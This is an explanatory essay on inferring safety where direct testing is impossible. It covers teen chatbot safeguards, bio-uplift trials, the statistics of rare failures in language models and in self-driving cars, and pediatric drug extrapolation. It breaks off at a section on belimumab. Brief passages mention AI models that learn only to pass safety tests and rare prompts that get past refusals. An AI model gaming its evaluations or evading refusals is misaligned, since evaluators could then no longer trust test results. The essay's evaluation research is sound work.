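# Validating AI behaviour where direct testing is unethical or too dangerous

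## Why some safety questions cannot be put to a direct test

Investigators usually find out whether a product is safe by using it under the conditions that matter and recording what happens. Drug companies give a new drug to patients, and car makers crash cars. Some safety questions cannot be tested this way, because the trial would injure people who ought not to bear the risk, or because a bad result would itself be a disaster. Investigators then test something else, such as adults in place of children or animals in place of people, and use the result to infer what would happen in the case they care about. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and the same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, above all for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

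### Two experiments nobody may run

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode for users under 18 that was supposed to notify parents of dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They opened more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating in explicit terms, and received no alerts. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that his team was advising teenagers not to use the product.

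A parent would want to know whether suicidal teenagers who confide in a chatbot come to more harm than they otherwise would. A direct test would recruit several thousand teenagers with suicidal thoughts, give a random half of them the chatbot, keep it from the rest, and count the suicide attempts and deaths after a year. No ethics board would approve this experiment, because the investigators would have to wait for children to get hurt.

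In the other case, which is biological, governments and AI developers want to know whether a frontier model would enable someone with little training to make a pathogen that could start an epidemic. To test this directly, researchers would give every volunteer a laboratory and half of them the model, then see who succeeded. The volunteers' consent would not justify the experiment, because the people who might catch the disease would not have agreed to it. Researchers instead run uplift trials, which compare how people perform on harmless substitute tasks with and without a model.

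### Four different obstacles

People tend to say "we can't test that" for four separate reasons, and each has its own remedy, if it has one at all.

Some tests are unethical because they would harm the people who take part, even if the harm went no further than the study. Consent, close supervision and a smaller exposure all help, but not enough to make such a test acceptable for a suicidal fifteen-year-old.

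Some tests could cause the disaster they are meant to study, and the harm would spread to people outside the test. No arrangement between investigator and subject can make up for that, so the investigator has to contain the danger or replace the dangerous part with something harmless.

Some events are so rare that a permissible test may still find none. If a chatbot drives one user in 100,000 to self-harm, a trial with 1,000 users will almost certainly end without a case. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a live study of a mental-health chatbot called Sona, faced a milder form of this problem. Suicidal thoughts might have been too rare among ordinary adult users to test the detection system, so in the second phase the investigators admitted only adults who scored above 5 on a standard questionnaire for depression or for anxiety. This produces more cases,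 but the participants have more symptoms than typical users, so the detection rate may differ between the two groups.

Some safety questions concern models that nobody has built yet, so they cannot be tested directly even with funding and permission. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews claims of this kind, including that near-future AI is capable of situational awareness. Its framework omits one of the usual checks on a measurement, agreement with an already validated standard, because no such standard exists for the properties in question.

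A single test can face several obstacles. The teenager experiment would wrong its subjects, and it would also need a very large trial because suicide is rare. The pathogen experiment could cause the disaster, and if the question is about next year's model, the situation to be tested does not exist yet. It is important to identify the actual obstacle, because a developer who cites ethics when the problem is rarity may only need more data.

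### The rules, and the people they leave out

Research-ethics rules deal mostly with harm to subjects and rest on informed consent. An adult who understands a risk may accept a good deal of it. Because a child cannot legally do this, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adds protections for children in subpart D of *45 CFR 46*, the federal regulation on human subjects. (Other subparts protect prisoners and pregnant women.) Parents must generally give permission, and a child who is capable of it must give assent, which means actively agreeing and not just failing to object.

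An institutional review board, the committee that vets a study in advance, may approve research involving children if the risk is minimal, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up. It may also approve a riskier study if the prospect of direct benefit to the child justifies the risk and the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. Without such a benefit, the risk may be only a "minor increase" over minimal, the study must be likely to yield knowledge of "vital importance" about the child's own disorder or condition, and both parents must normally agree. Any other study goes to the Secretary of HHS, who consults experts and the public before deciding.

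The rules allow some research on suicidal teenagers. A trial of a chatbot meant to treat their depression could be approved because it might benefit them. A trial that counts harms offers them no benefit, and nobody could call a death a minor increase over minimal risk. Subpart D covers research that HHS conducts or supports, but not a company's decision to release a chatbot to teenagers at large, so a careful study of two hundred teenagers can face more scrutiny under it than the release did.

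Critics of exclusion argue that a group left out of trials usually gets the product anyway, without evidence of how it affects them. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, cite the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine practice. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers. They also point out that investigators sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients, often on haphazard grounds, and that even the most effective antidepressants for adults have doubtful effects in children.

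Some chatbot research also excludes minors and people at risk of suicide. *Safety and User Experience*, a randomised trial comparing generative and rule-based versions of the Woebot chatbot, enrolled 160 people aged 18 or over. The Sona study also took only adults. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a review of trials on depression and anxiety, excluded children under 14, citing guardian consent and ethics, and everyone at risk of suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* looked for evidence on people at risk, but it accepted studies that had only simulated them. Teenagers already use chatbots. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported on OpenAI's first account of teen use at a time of rapid adoption.

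The complaint that children are excluded from trials is a good argument for more trials that might benefit the children who take part, but it does not justify trials that count harms. Those remain forbidden however badly anyone wants the answer, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Drug regulators have a guideline on when results from adults may stand in for trials in children, and chatbot developers increasingly rely on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person in crisis.

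### Reference, target and what carries over

All such substitutes have the same structure. The *target* is the population or situation the safety claim is about, which nobody can test directly. The *reference* is one that somebody has tested. *Extrapolation* applies a finding from the reference to the target, based on stated similarities between them. For benoxaprofen, extrapolation from people aged 18 to 65 (the reference) to the elderly (the target) failed.

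An *endpoint* is the outcome that a study measures, such as survival. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest, and it can mislead even when a study tests the right population. Doctors once gave antiarrhythmic drugs after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which were thought to lead to sudden death. Howick and colleagues recount a later randomised trial in which 4.5% of patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within about ten months, against 1.2% on placebo. The drugs had set off some other process that nobody suspected. A parental alert is likewise a surrogate for the teenager's safety, and an alert that works perfectly might still prevent very little harm.

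*External validity* is the extent to which an effect holds across other persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. AI adds more factors to this list. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a result from one model version, on a narrow task, with users who know AI well, may not transfer to another model, another task or less experienced users. It advises treating a single study as information about one configuration.

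*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three requirements for inferring from a safety test how a model will behave in deployment. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise. The test inputs must represent what users will actually send. A pass must reflect some underlying safety property, since a model may have only learned to pass the test. An investigator can meet the first requirement with more work, but the other two are claims about the target of the inference, which the investigator cannot access.

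### The extrapolator's circle

In the 1990s, the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks challenged animal experiments by asking how anyone would know that the reference resembles the target closely enough. Daniel Steel named this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Suppose a chemical X causes cancer Y in rats through an intermediate step Z. To apply this result to humans, we would like to show that X produces Z in humans and that Z then produces Y. But that evidence would itself show that X causes cancer in humans, making the rat study unnecessary, and without it we are guessing that humans respond as rats do.

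Statistical adjustment does not get around this. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, takes the case of smaller school classes, which might help pupils more where the teachers are better. If W is teacher quality, then

effect of smaller classes = b + g × W

where b is the effect that does not depend on the teacher and g is the extra effect for each unit of quality. The tempting procedure is to estimate b and g in the reference schools, look up W for the target schools, and put it into the formula. That works only if b and g are the same in both places. The surest way to learn g in the target is to vary class size there and watch, and this is the experiment that the extrapolation was meant to replace. The chatbot case has the same shape. A survey can establish how lonely suicidal teenagers are. It can't establish that loneliness changes a chatbot's effect on a fifteen-year-old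 in the way it does for a forty-year-old.

Steel replies that the investigator does not need the whole chain. In his method, *comparative process tracing*, the investigator first works out the mechanism in the reference. They then compare reference and target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters, preferably at a late stage through which any effect has to pass. If the mechanisms match at that bottleneck, any differences further upstream have not mattered.

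Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but not, as far as experiments had shown, in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Nobody could ethically feed people aflatoxin to find out whether humans were more like rats or mice. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* goes through Steel's comparison of the three species. The first phase of metabolism was much the same in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The product then bound to DNA in rat liver cells and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in a dish. The rat was therefore the better guide. Trott reasonably doubts part of this comparison because it sets cells inside living rats against human cells in a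 dish, and the dish itself could account for some of the differences or similarities.

Howick and colleagues do not think Steel has solved the problem. They argue that the evidence of similar metabolism came from studies that included humans or human samples, which made the rodent study redundant. They also question how anyone can be sure of having found the real bottleneck, with no other path around it. They use the antiarrhythmic drugs as an example of a case where nobody had seen the other path.

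The charge of redundancy seems too quick, because mutations in a dish are not tumours and the rat results connected the two. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) better describes the circle as a "bind" that comes in degrees. The question is how much the reference result still adds to one's conclusion about the target, or to one's confidence in that conclusion, once the evidence from the target is in. By that measure, the rat results still added a good deal. The worry about unseen paths is harder to answer, and it is worse where the mechanism is poorly understood.

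A further limit applies to predicting what will happen when something arrives in a place for the first time, because there may be no local data to compare. Khosrowi separates this from attributing a known harm to its cause, which was the task in the aflatoxin case, where people had already eaten the poison and some already had the cancer. Free bed nets, for example, may cut malaria in one region because people hang them over their beds, while people in another region might fish with them. If nobody in the second region has ever received a net, there are no data on how people there use them. Of the two cases at the start, the one about teenagers is at least partly a matter of attribution, since they already talk to chatbots. Whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model still in development is purely a question of prediction.

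Khosrowi suggests two partial solutions. One is to test part of the chain on its own, such as whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes caught in the new region. The other is to ask the people there what they would do with a net, knowing that they may be wrong or have reasons to mislead. The first works fairly well for AI, since an investigator can check a model's advice on a single harmless laboratory step. Asking the model what it would do is less reliable. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that even accurate answers about particular situations would not settle how the model behaves in general, because nobody can assume it will behave similarly in situations the questions left out.

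## How much a clean record can prove about rare harms

When investigators are allowed to test for a rare harm, they usually end up with a clean record, meaning many trials and no failures. Such a record supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, which a short calculation gives, although people tend to read it as proof of safety.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be without making a clean record too surprising? By convention, "too surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is where

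(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the product has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the trials.

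Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations with a chatbot and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per million, so if the public holds a billion conversations, the clean record is compatible with 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million clean conversations, and even that rate would mean 100 failures in a billion.

### What breaks the bound

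The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the system does not change, and that the test has the same mix of uses as real life.

Test conversations are often variations on the same scenario. If a developer writes 1,000 scenarios and generates 1,000 wordings of each, it has a million conversations. But if the wording hardly affects the AI's behaviour, it has only about 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per thousand. Salako and Muhammad (2026) concede in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is only approximate for the software they study, because one decision on the road affects the next.

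Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Strictly, then, a developer who retrains a chatbot after each bad reply has to start counting failure-free use from zero each time.

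The mix of uses matters because a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is with a teenager in crisis. A million representative conversations then include about 100 of these, and a clean record can't bound the failure rate in that group any lower than 3 in 100.

The bound also assumes that the person or model grading the conversations recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The type of failure matters too. A car's safety monitor can miss a danger or brake for no reason, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

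### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That estimate covers only one of an aircraft's many critical systems.

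*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Debugging a program until it meets the requirement is no faster. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the rest are increasingly hard to find. In data from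 some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. A system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Chatbots are closer to this exception than to flight control, since a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and the main obstacle to running 30 million conversations is money. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very large test runs feasible, and that the doubt had moved to whether anyone could trust the test set-up and the judge of the outputs. In chatbot tests, another language model often judges the outputs.

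Car testing is harder to speed up. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how safe they are compared with American human drivers. All the answers below are for 95% confidence.

| What the cars must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
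|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (with 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The figures in the second row are much larger because estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 observed failures. For deaths, the same fleet would need 400 years.

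In December 2025 a member of a system-safety mailing list called the 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked what anyone could know before allowing mass operation, whereas a fleet that large could exist only after mass operation had been allowed. He accepts that the calculation wrongly assumes cars and roads don't change, but still finds it useful because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly overoptimistic.

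Deployment has since provided a direct check on a large scale. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. This is far more than the table requires for injuries. For deaths, it only roughly matches the smallest figure in the table, which would show parity with human drivers only if nobody had died. The record also covers a narrow range of conditions, since the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

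### What prior knowledge adds

Bayesian statistics combines the clean record with a *prior*, a probability representing what the investigator believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts out knowing nothing should, after t hours without a failure, give even odds that the system will run for another t hours. For this observer, even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of testing. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds of the system surviving a million, essentially has to believe before the test that it will last that long.

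Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this approach to RAND's 275 million miles. Their main input was the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car had met its design goal, here a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They then assumed the worst case for the remaining doubt by placing it on a death rate just above the human one, which takes the most miles without a death to rule out.

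Final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 in the car's favour. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the clean driving has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. One who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which have to grow 171-fold. That takes 476 million miles, well over RAND's figure.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues would accept simulation results, verification of a simple backup system that stops the car without relying on machine learning, or the later record of similar systems that had passed the same checks. But a good track record is weaker evidence than people think. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n and an observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in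 a row would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is not safe. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such resemblance in software.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much driving an updated car needs if the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. It needs none if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, about 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80% confidence. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the strong belief in the design goal applied only to the old version. This result should concern AI developers, who replace their models often.

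### Forecasting from near misses

All these calculations count each trial as a pass or a failure. Tests of a language model can often provide more information, because the same query can produce different replies. A query that got a safe answer in the test may get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that the test was too small to show.

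1. Draw a test set, say 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a reply shows the bad behaviour. One can sample many replies and count, or compute the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
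4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note S, the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions the top scores lie near a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. Fit a and b.
5. In a deployment of n queries, the worst should be roughly the one-in-n query. Set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

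Suppose, for example, that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in volume, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts, although the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have produced none.

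The same curve gives the chance of at least one bad reply across the whole deployment, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce a bad reply. A thousand queries, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad reply, produce at least one 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then checked forecasts made from small subsets against results from larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst query, the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with 72% of forecasts too low. Most of these tests used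 the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller test with freely sampled replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

Jones and colleagues did not test deployments where the kinds of query differed from those in the evaluation, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets. Ten points is also a small number for fitting a line.

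*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the forecast goes wrong. Random noise usually makes it too high. If the line bends beyond the test data, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals. A test set of a million prompts probably contains none of these, while a deployment of ten billion contains about 100. Test results on ordinary prompts may not reveal that they exist.

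They then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The method forecast too low a maximum score for all eleven language models they tested. This is worse than the original result, and I would guess that the reason is the variety of the prompts, since Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from a single instruction.

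Other work from 2026 improves the inputs to the forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) introduces a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk, then uses the estimates to forecast the risk of unseen queries. Its test data were 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, split at random. Nearly every request would therefore have appeared on both sides of the split, so the forecast was barely tested on rare new kinds of query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates for individual rare events, which could also be used in the forecast. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead searches for the regions of possible prompts where severe behaviour is concentrated. According to that paper, even OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a behaviour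 occurs under realistic prompts, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

Deliberately searching for failures can find kinds of query that a random sample would miss, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even during evaluation. They propose changing the model so that its ordinary behaviour better predicts its worst behaviour. During training they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, use the first to forecast the model's behaviour on the second, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold in a simple grid world with rare traps. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as, or more than, training directly against that risk. On the toxic prompts the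 gain was smaller, typically about threefold. However, the training can only use inputs that somebody has collected, so a kind of query missing from the larger set could still cause failures the developer did not expect.

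## Extrapolating from adults to children

When a drug has passed its trials in adults, regulators have to decide how much of that evidence applies to children. Repeating every trial exposes some children to placebos and delays the drug for the rest, but if regulators rely only on the adult evidence, children may take a drug that nobody has tested in a growing body.

Europe and the United States now share a guideline on the choices in between. The International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted it as E11A in August 2024. The European Medicines Agency published it as *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration issued it as non-binding advice in *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024).

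### The concept and the plan

Under E11A, a company first writes an *extrapolation concept*, which compares adults and children on disease, drug pharmacology and response to treatment. It sets out how far the adult evidence applies to children and what remains unknown.

The company compares the disease's causes, its course and the way doctors define and measure it in adults and children. Only some forms of a disease may be similar in both groups. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both. A company can therefore extrapolate only for patients with that form.

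Drug pharmacology covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and how the drug acts. Response to treatment is the effect that a given amount of drug in the body has on the patient. If infants lack a receptor for their first six months, a drug that acts only on that receptor won't help them at any dose.

Regulators often used to treat similarity of disease as a yes-or-no question. Under E11A it is a matter of degree, and the weaker the similarity, the more evidence the company has to collect from children. The *extrapolation plan* lists the studies that will supply this evidence. They range from checking only that children get the same amount of drug in their blood as adults to running a randomised controlled trial. In a few cases, where the existing evidence is very good, the company may need no new data. This is a practical answer to the extrapolator's circle,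 since the company studies children only where the adult evidence is not enough.

### Matching the exposure

The cheapest plan is *exposure matching*. Exposure is the amount of the drug in the body, measured for example as the peak level in the blood, the lowest level between doses, or the total over time.

1. From the adult trials, the company finds the range of exposures that was safe and effective.
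2. It uses a mathematical model to predict which doses will put children in that range. Body weight usually matters most, but in newborns and infants the maturity of the organs matters too.
3. A small group of children takes the drug and gives blood samples.
4. The company compares their exposures with the adult range and adjusts the dose if necessary.

The right measure of exposure may differ for benefit and harm. Total exposure or the lowest level may predict how well a drug works, while the peak level may better predict side effects. Two groups with the same average exposure may also have very different numbers of people outside the target range, so EMA suggests simulating what percentage of children at each age or weight would fall inside it.

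The blood level is a surrogate for the benefit. It can replace a trial only if there is strong evidence that the disease is similar and that the same exposure has the same effect in children. (Vaccine developers use antibody levels in a similar way.)

### Borrowing adult data

If exposure matching isn't enough, the company may run a trial in children that is too small to settle the question alone and combine its results with those from adults, which statisticians call *borrowing*.

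Suppose a drug's estimated effect in adults is 0.50, on a scale where zero means no effect, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.10. A small trial in children finds an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.25. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so for the children it runs from −0.19 to 0.79. Because this includes zero, the trial on its own cannot rule out that the drug has no effect in children.

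To combine the two results, an analyst weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. This gives the adult result a weight of 100 and the child result a weight of 16. The analyst can then discount the adult data by a fraction a, where 0 ignores them and 1 counts them in full:

combined effect = (100a × 0.50 + 16 × 0.30) / (100a + 16)

standard error = 1 / √(100a + 16)

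| Weight of the adult data (a) | Combined effect (standard error) | 95% interval | Lowest child result that would still exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.30 (0.25) | −0.19 to 0.79 | 0.49 |
| One-fifth (0.2) | 0.41 (0.17) | 0.08 to 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Full (1) | 0.47 (0.09) | 0.29 to 0.65 | −1.81 |

The last column shows the danger of borrowing too much. With full borrowing, the analysis would have found the drug effective in children even if their trial had shown it harming them more than three times as much as it helped adults, so there would have been little point in running the trial. At one-fifth weight, the children's result still matters, because it has to reach at least 0.11 for the analysis to find the drug effective.

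In this example, the combined interval first excludes zero when the adult data have a weight of about 11%. Finding that threshold is called a *tipping point analysis*, and it lets readers decide whether the adult data deserve that much weight. The EMA also wants companies to always report the result from the children alone.

Unlike a fixed discount, a *mixture prior* gives the adult data less weight when the children's results clash with them. The analyst starts with, say, even odds that the adult result applies to children or that it is irrelevant and the effect could lie anywhere in a wide range around zero, here with a standard error of 1. The observed effect of 0.30 is close enough to the adult result to raise the probability that it applies from 50% to about 75%. An effect of −0.50 would have cut that probability to less than 1%, and the adult data would have had almost no influence.

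The 50% is a degree of belief that adults are a good guide to children, whereas a is the fraction of the adult information that the analyst uses. They are easy to confuse because people call both weights. The mixture also depends on how wide the second range is, and EMA warns that too wide a range gives weight to effects that no clinician would find plausible.

### Safety is a separate question

Even if a drug works equally well in children, it may harm them in ways it does not harm adults. Regulators used to consider it generally unacceptable to extrapolate safety from adults to children. Under E11A, a company may now use adult safety data to decide how much it needs to collect from children, but it has to justify this separately from the case for efficacy.

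Some harms cannot show up in adults. For example, corticosteroids can slow growth in children who have not reached puberty, but a trial in adults could not detect this because adults have stopped growing. Such effects may take years to appear, so companies may have to keep collecting data after approval. EMA also advises considering more safety data from children when the drug belongs to a new class, or when the effective dose is close to the toxic one.

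### Seizure drugs

Partial-onset seizures, also called focal seizures, start in one area of the brain. For years the FDA required at least one controlled pediatric trial before it would approve a drug for these seizures in children. It now accepts evidence of efficacy in adults for children as young as one month.

Part of the evidence for this change came from *Efficacy of antiepileptic drugs in adults predicts efficacy in children* (2012), a review of 30 trials of drugs that patients added to their existing treatment. After subtracting the reduction on placebo, the median reduction in seizures ranged from 7.0% to 58.6% across groups of adults and from 10.5% to 31.2% across groups of children aged 2 to 18. The difference from placebo was statistically significant in 40 of 46 adult groups and in all six child groups.

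The review is good evidence that drugs which help adults also tend to help children, but the ranges are too wide to show that the drugs help both groups equally. Only six of the trials were in children, and the funding came from UCB Pharma, a maker of seizure drugs, according to Brain & Life's *Making Newer Antiepileptic Drugs Available to Children*.

The FDA also ran its own analyses and found a similar relationship between drug exposure and seizure reduction in adults and in children aged four and over (*Drugs for Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures*, 2024). However, the analyses used drugs already approved for both groups. This biases the comparison towards similarity, because a drug that worked in adults but failed in children would not have been included.

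In November 2015 the FDA allowed extrapolation to children aged four and over, and ruled it out for younger children. It later lowered the limit to two years and then to one month (Freilich, 2021, *Clinical Review*). For the youngest children, the agency relied on the finding that their seizures are easy to identify and very similar to those of older patients.

A company still has to match adult drug exposures in patients aged one month to 16 years, and then study safety. The FDA generally expects at least 100 children to take the drug for six months or more. By the rule of three, if none of the 100 suffers a particular harm, as many as 3% of children might still suffer it.

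The extrapolation was right for lacosamide, one of these drugs. The FDA approved it for children aged four and over in 2017 based on the adult evidence, according to the agency's *Summary Review*. *Efficacy and tolerability of adjunctive lacosamide in pediatric patients with focal seizures* (2019) later reported a randomised trial of 343 patients aged 4 to 16. Seizures fell 31.7% more on lacosamide than on placebo, and they fell by at least half in 52.9% of patients on the drug, compared with 33.3% on placebo.

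By contrast, a trial of 255 children under four found that seizures fell only 3.2% more on lacosamide than on placebo, a difference well within chance. *Pitfalls of using video-EEG for a trial endpoint in children* (2024) attributes at least some of the uncertainty to the measurement. The trial in older children had used seizure diaries, while this one counted seizures on video recordings combined with traces of brain activity. Doctors at the trial sites and a central reader often disagreed about what the recordings showed. Their agreement on whether a child had had at least two focal seizures scored 0.01 before treatment and 0.23 after, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

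The FDA approved lacosamide for children from one month of age in 2021, relying on extrapolation for efficacy and using the trial as evidence of safety. This was defensible, because the trial's readers could not agree on the seizures, which made it poor evidence that the drug fails. But the trial also provides no evidence that the drug works. *Treatment of Focal-Onset Seizures in Children* reviewed the trials behind such approvals and found almost no efficacy data for children under two or three.

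Children and adults differ more clearly in how they respond to placebo. *Greater Response to Placebo in Children Than in Adults*, a review of trials in drug-resistant partial epilepsy, found that children improve more on placebo. This matters because a trial measures a drug's effect as the difference from placebo. Suppose seizures fall by 50% on a drug in both groups, but by 10% on placebo in adults and 20% in children. The difference is 40 percentage points in adults and 30 in children, so the adult figure would overstate what the drug adds for a child. A company relying on the adult figure would also plan too small a trial in children.

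### Belimumab in childhood lupus

In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The disease is rare in children, with fewer than one new case per 100,000 children each year. Belimumab, an antibody that blocks a signal to some of the immune cells involved, was approved for adults in 2011. The two main adult trials enrolled 819 and 865 patients, but the trial in children enrolled only 93.

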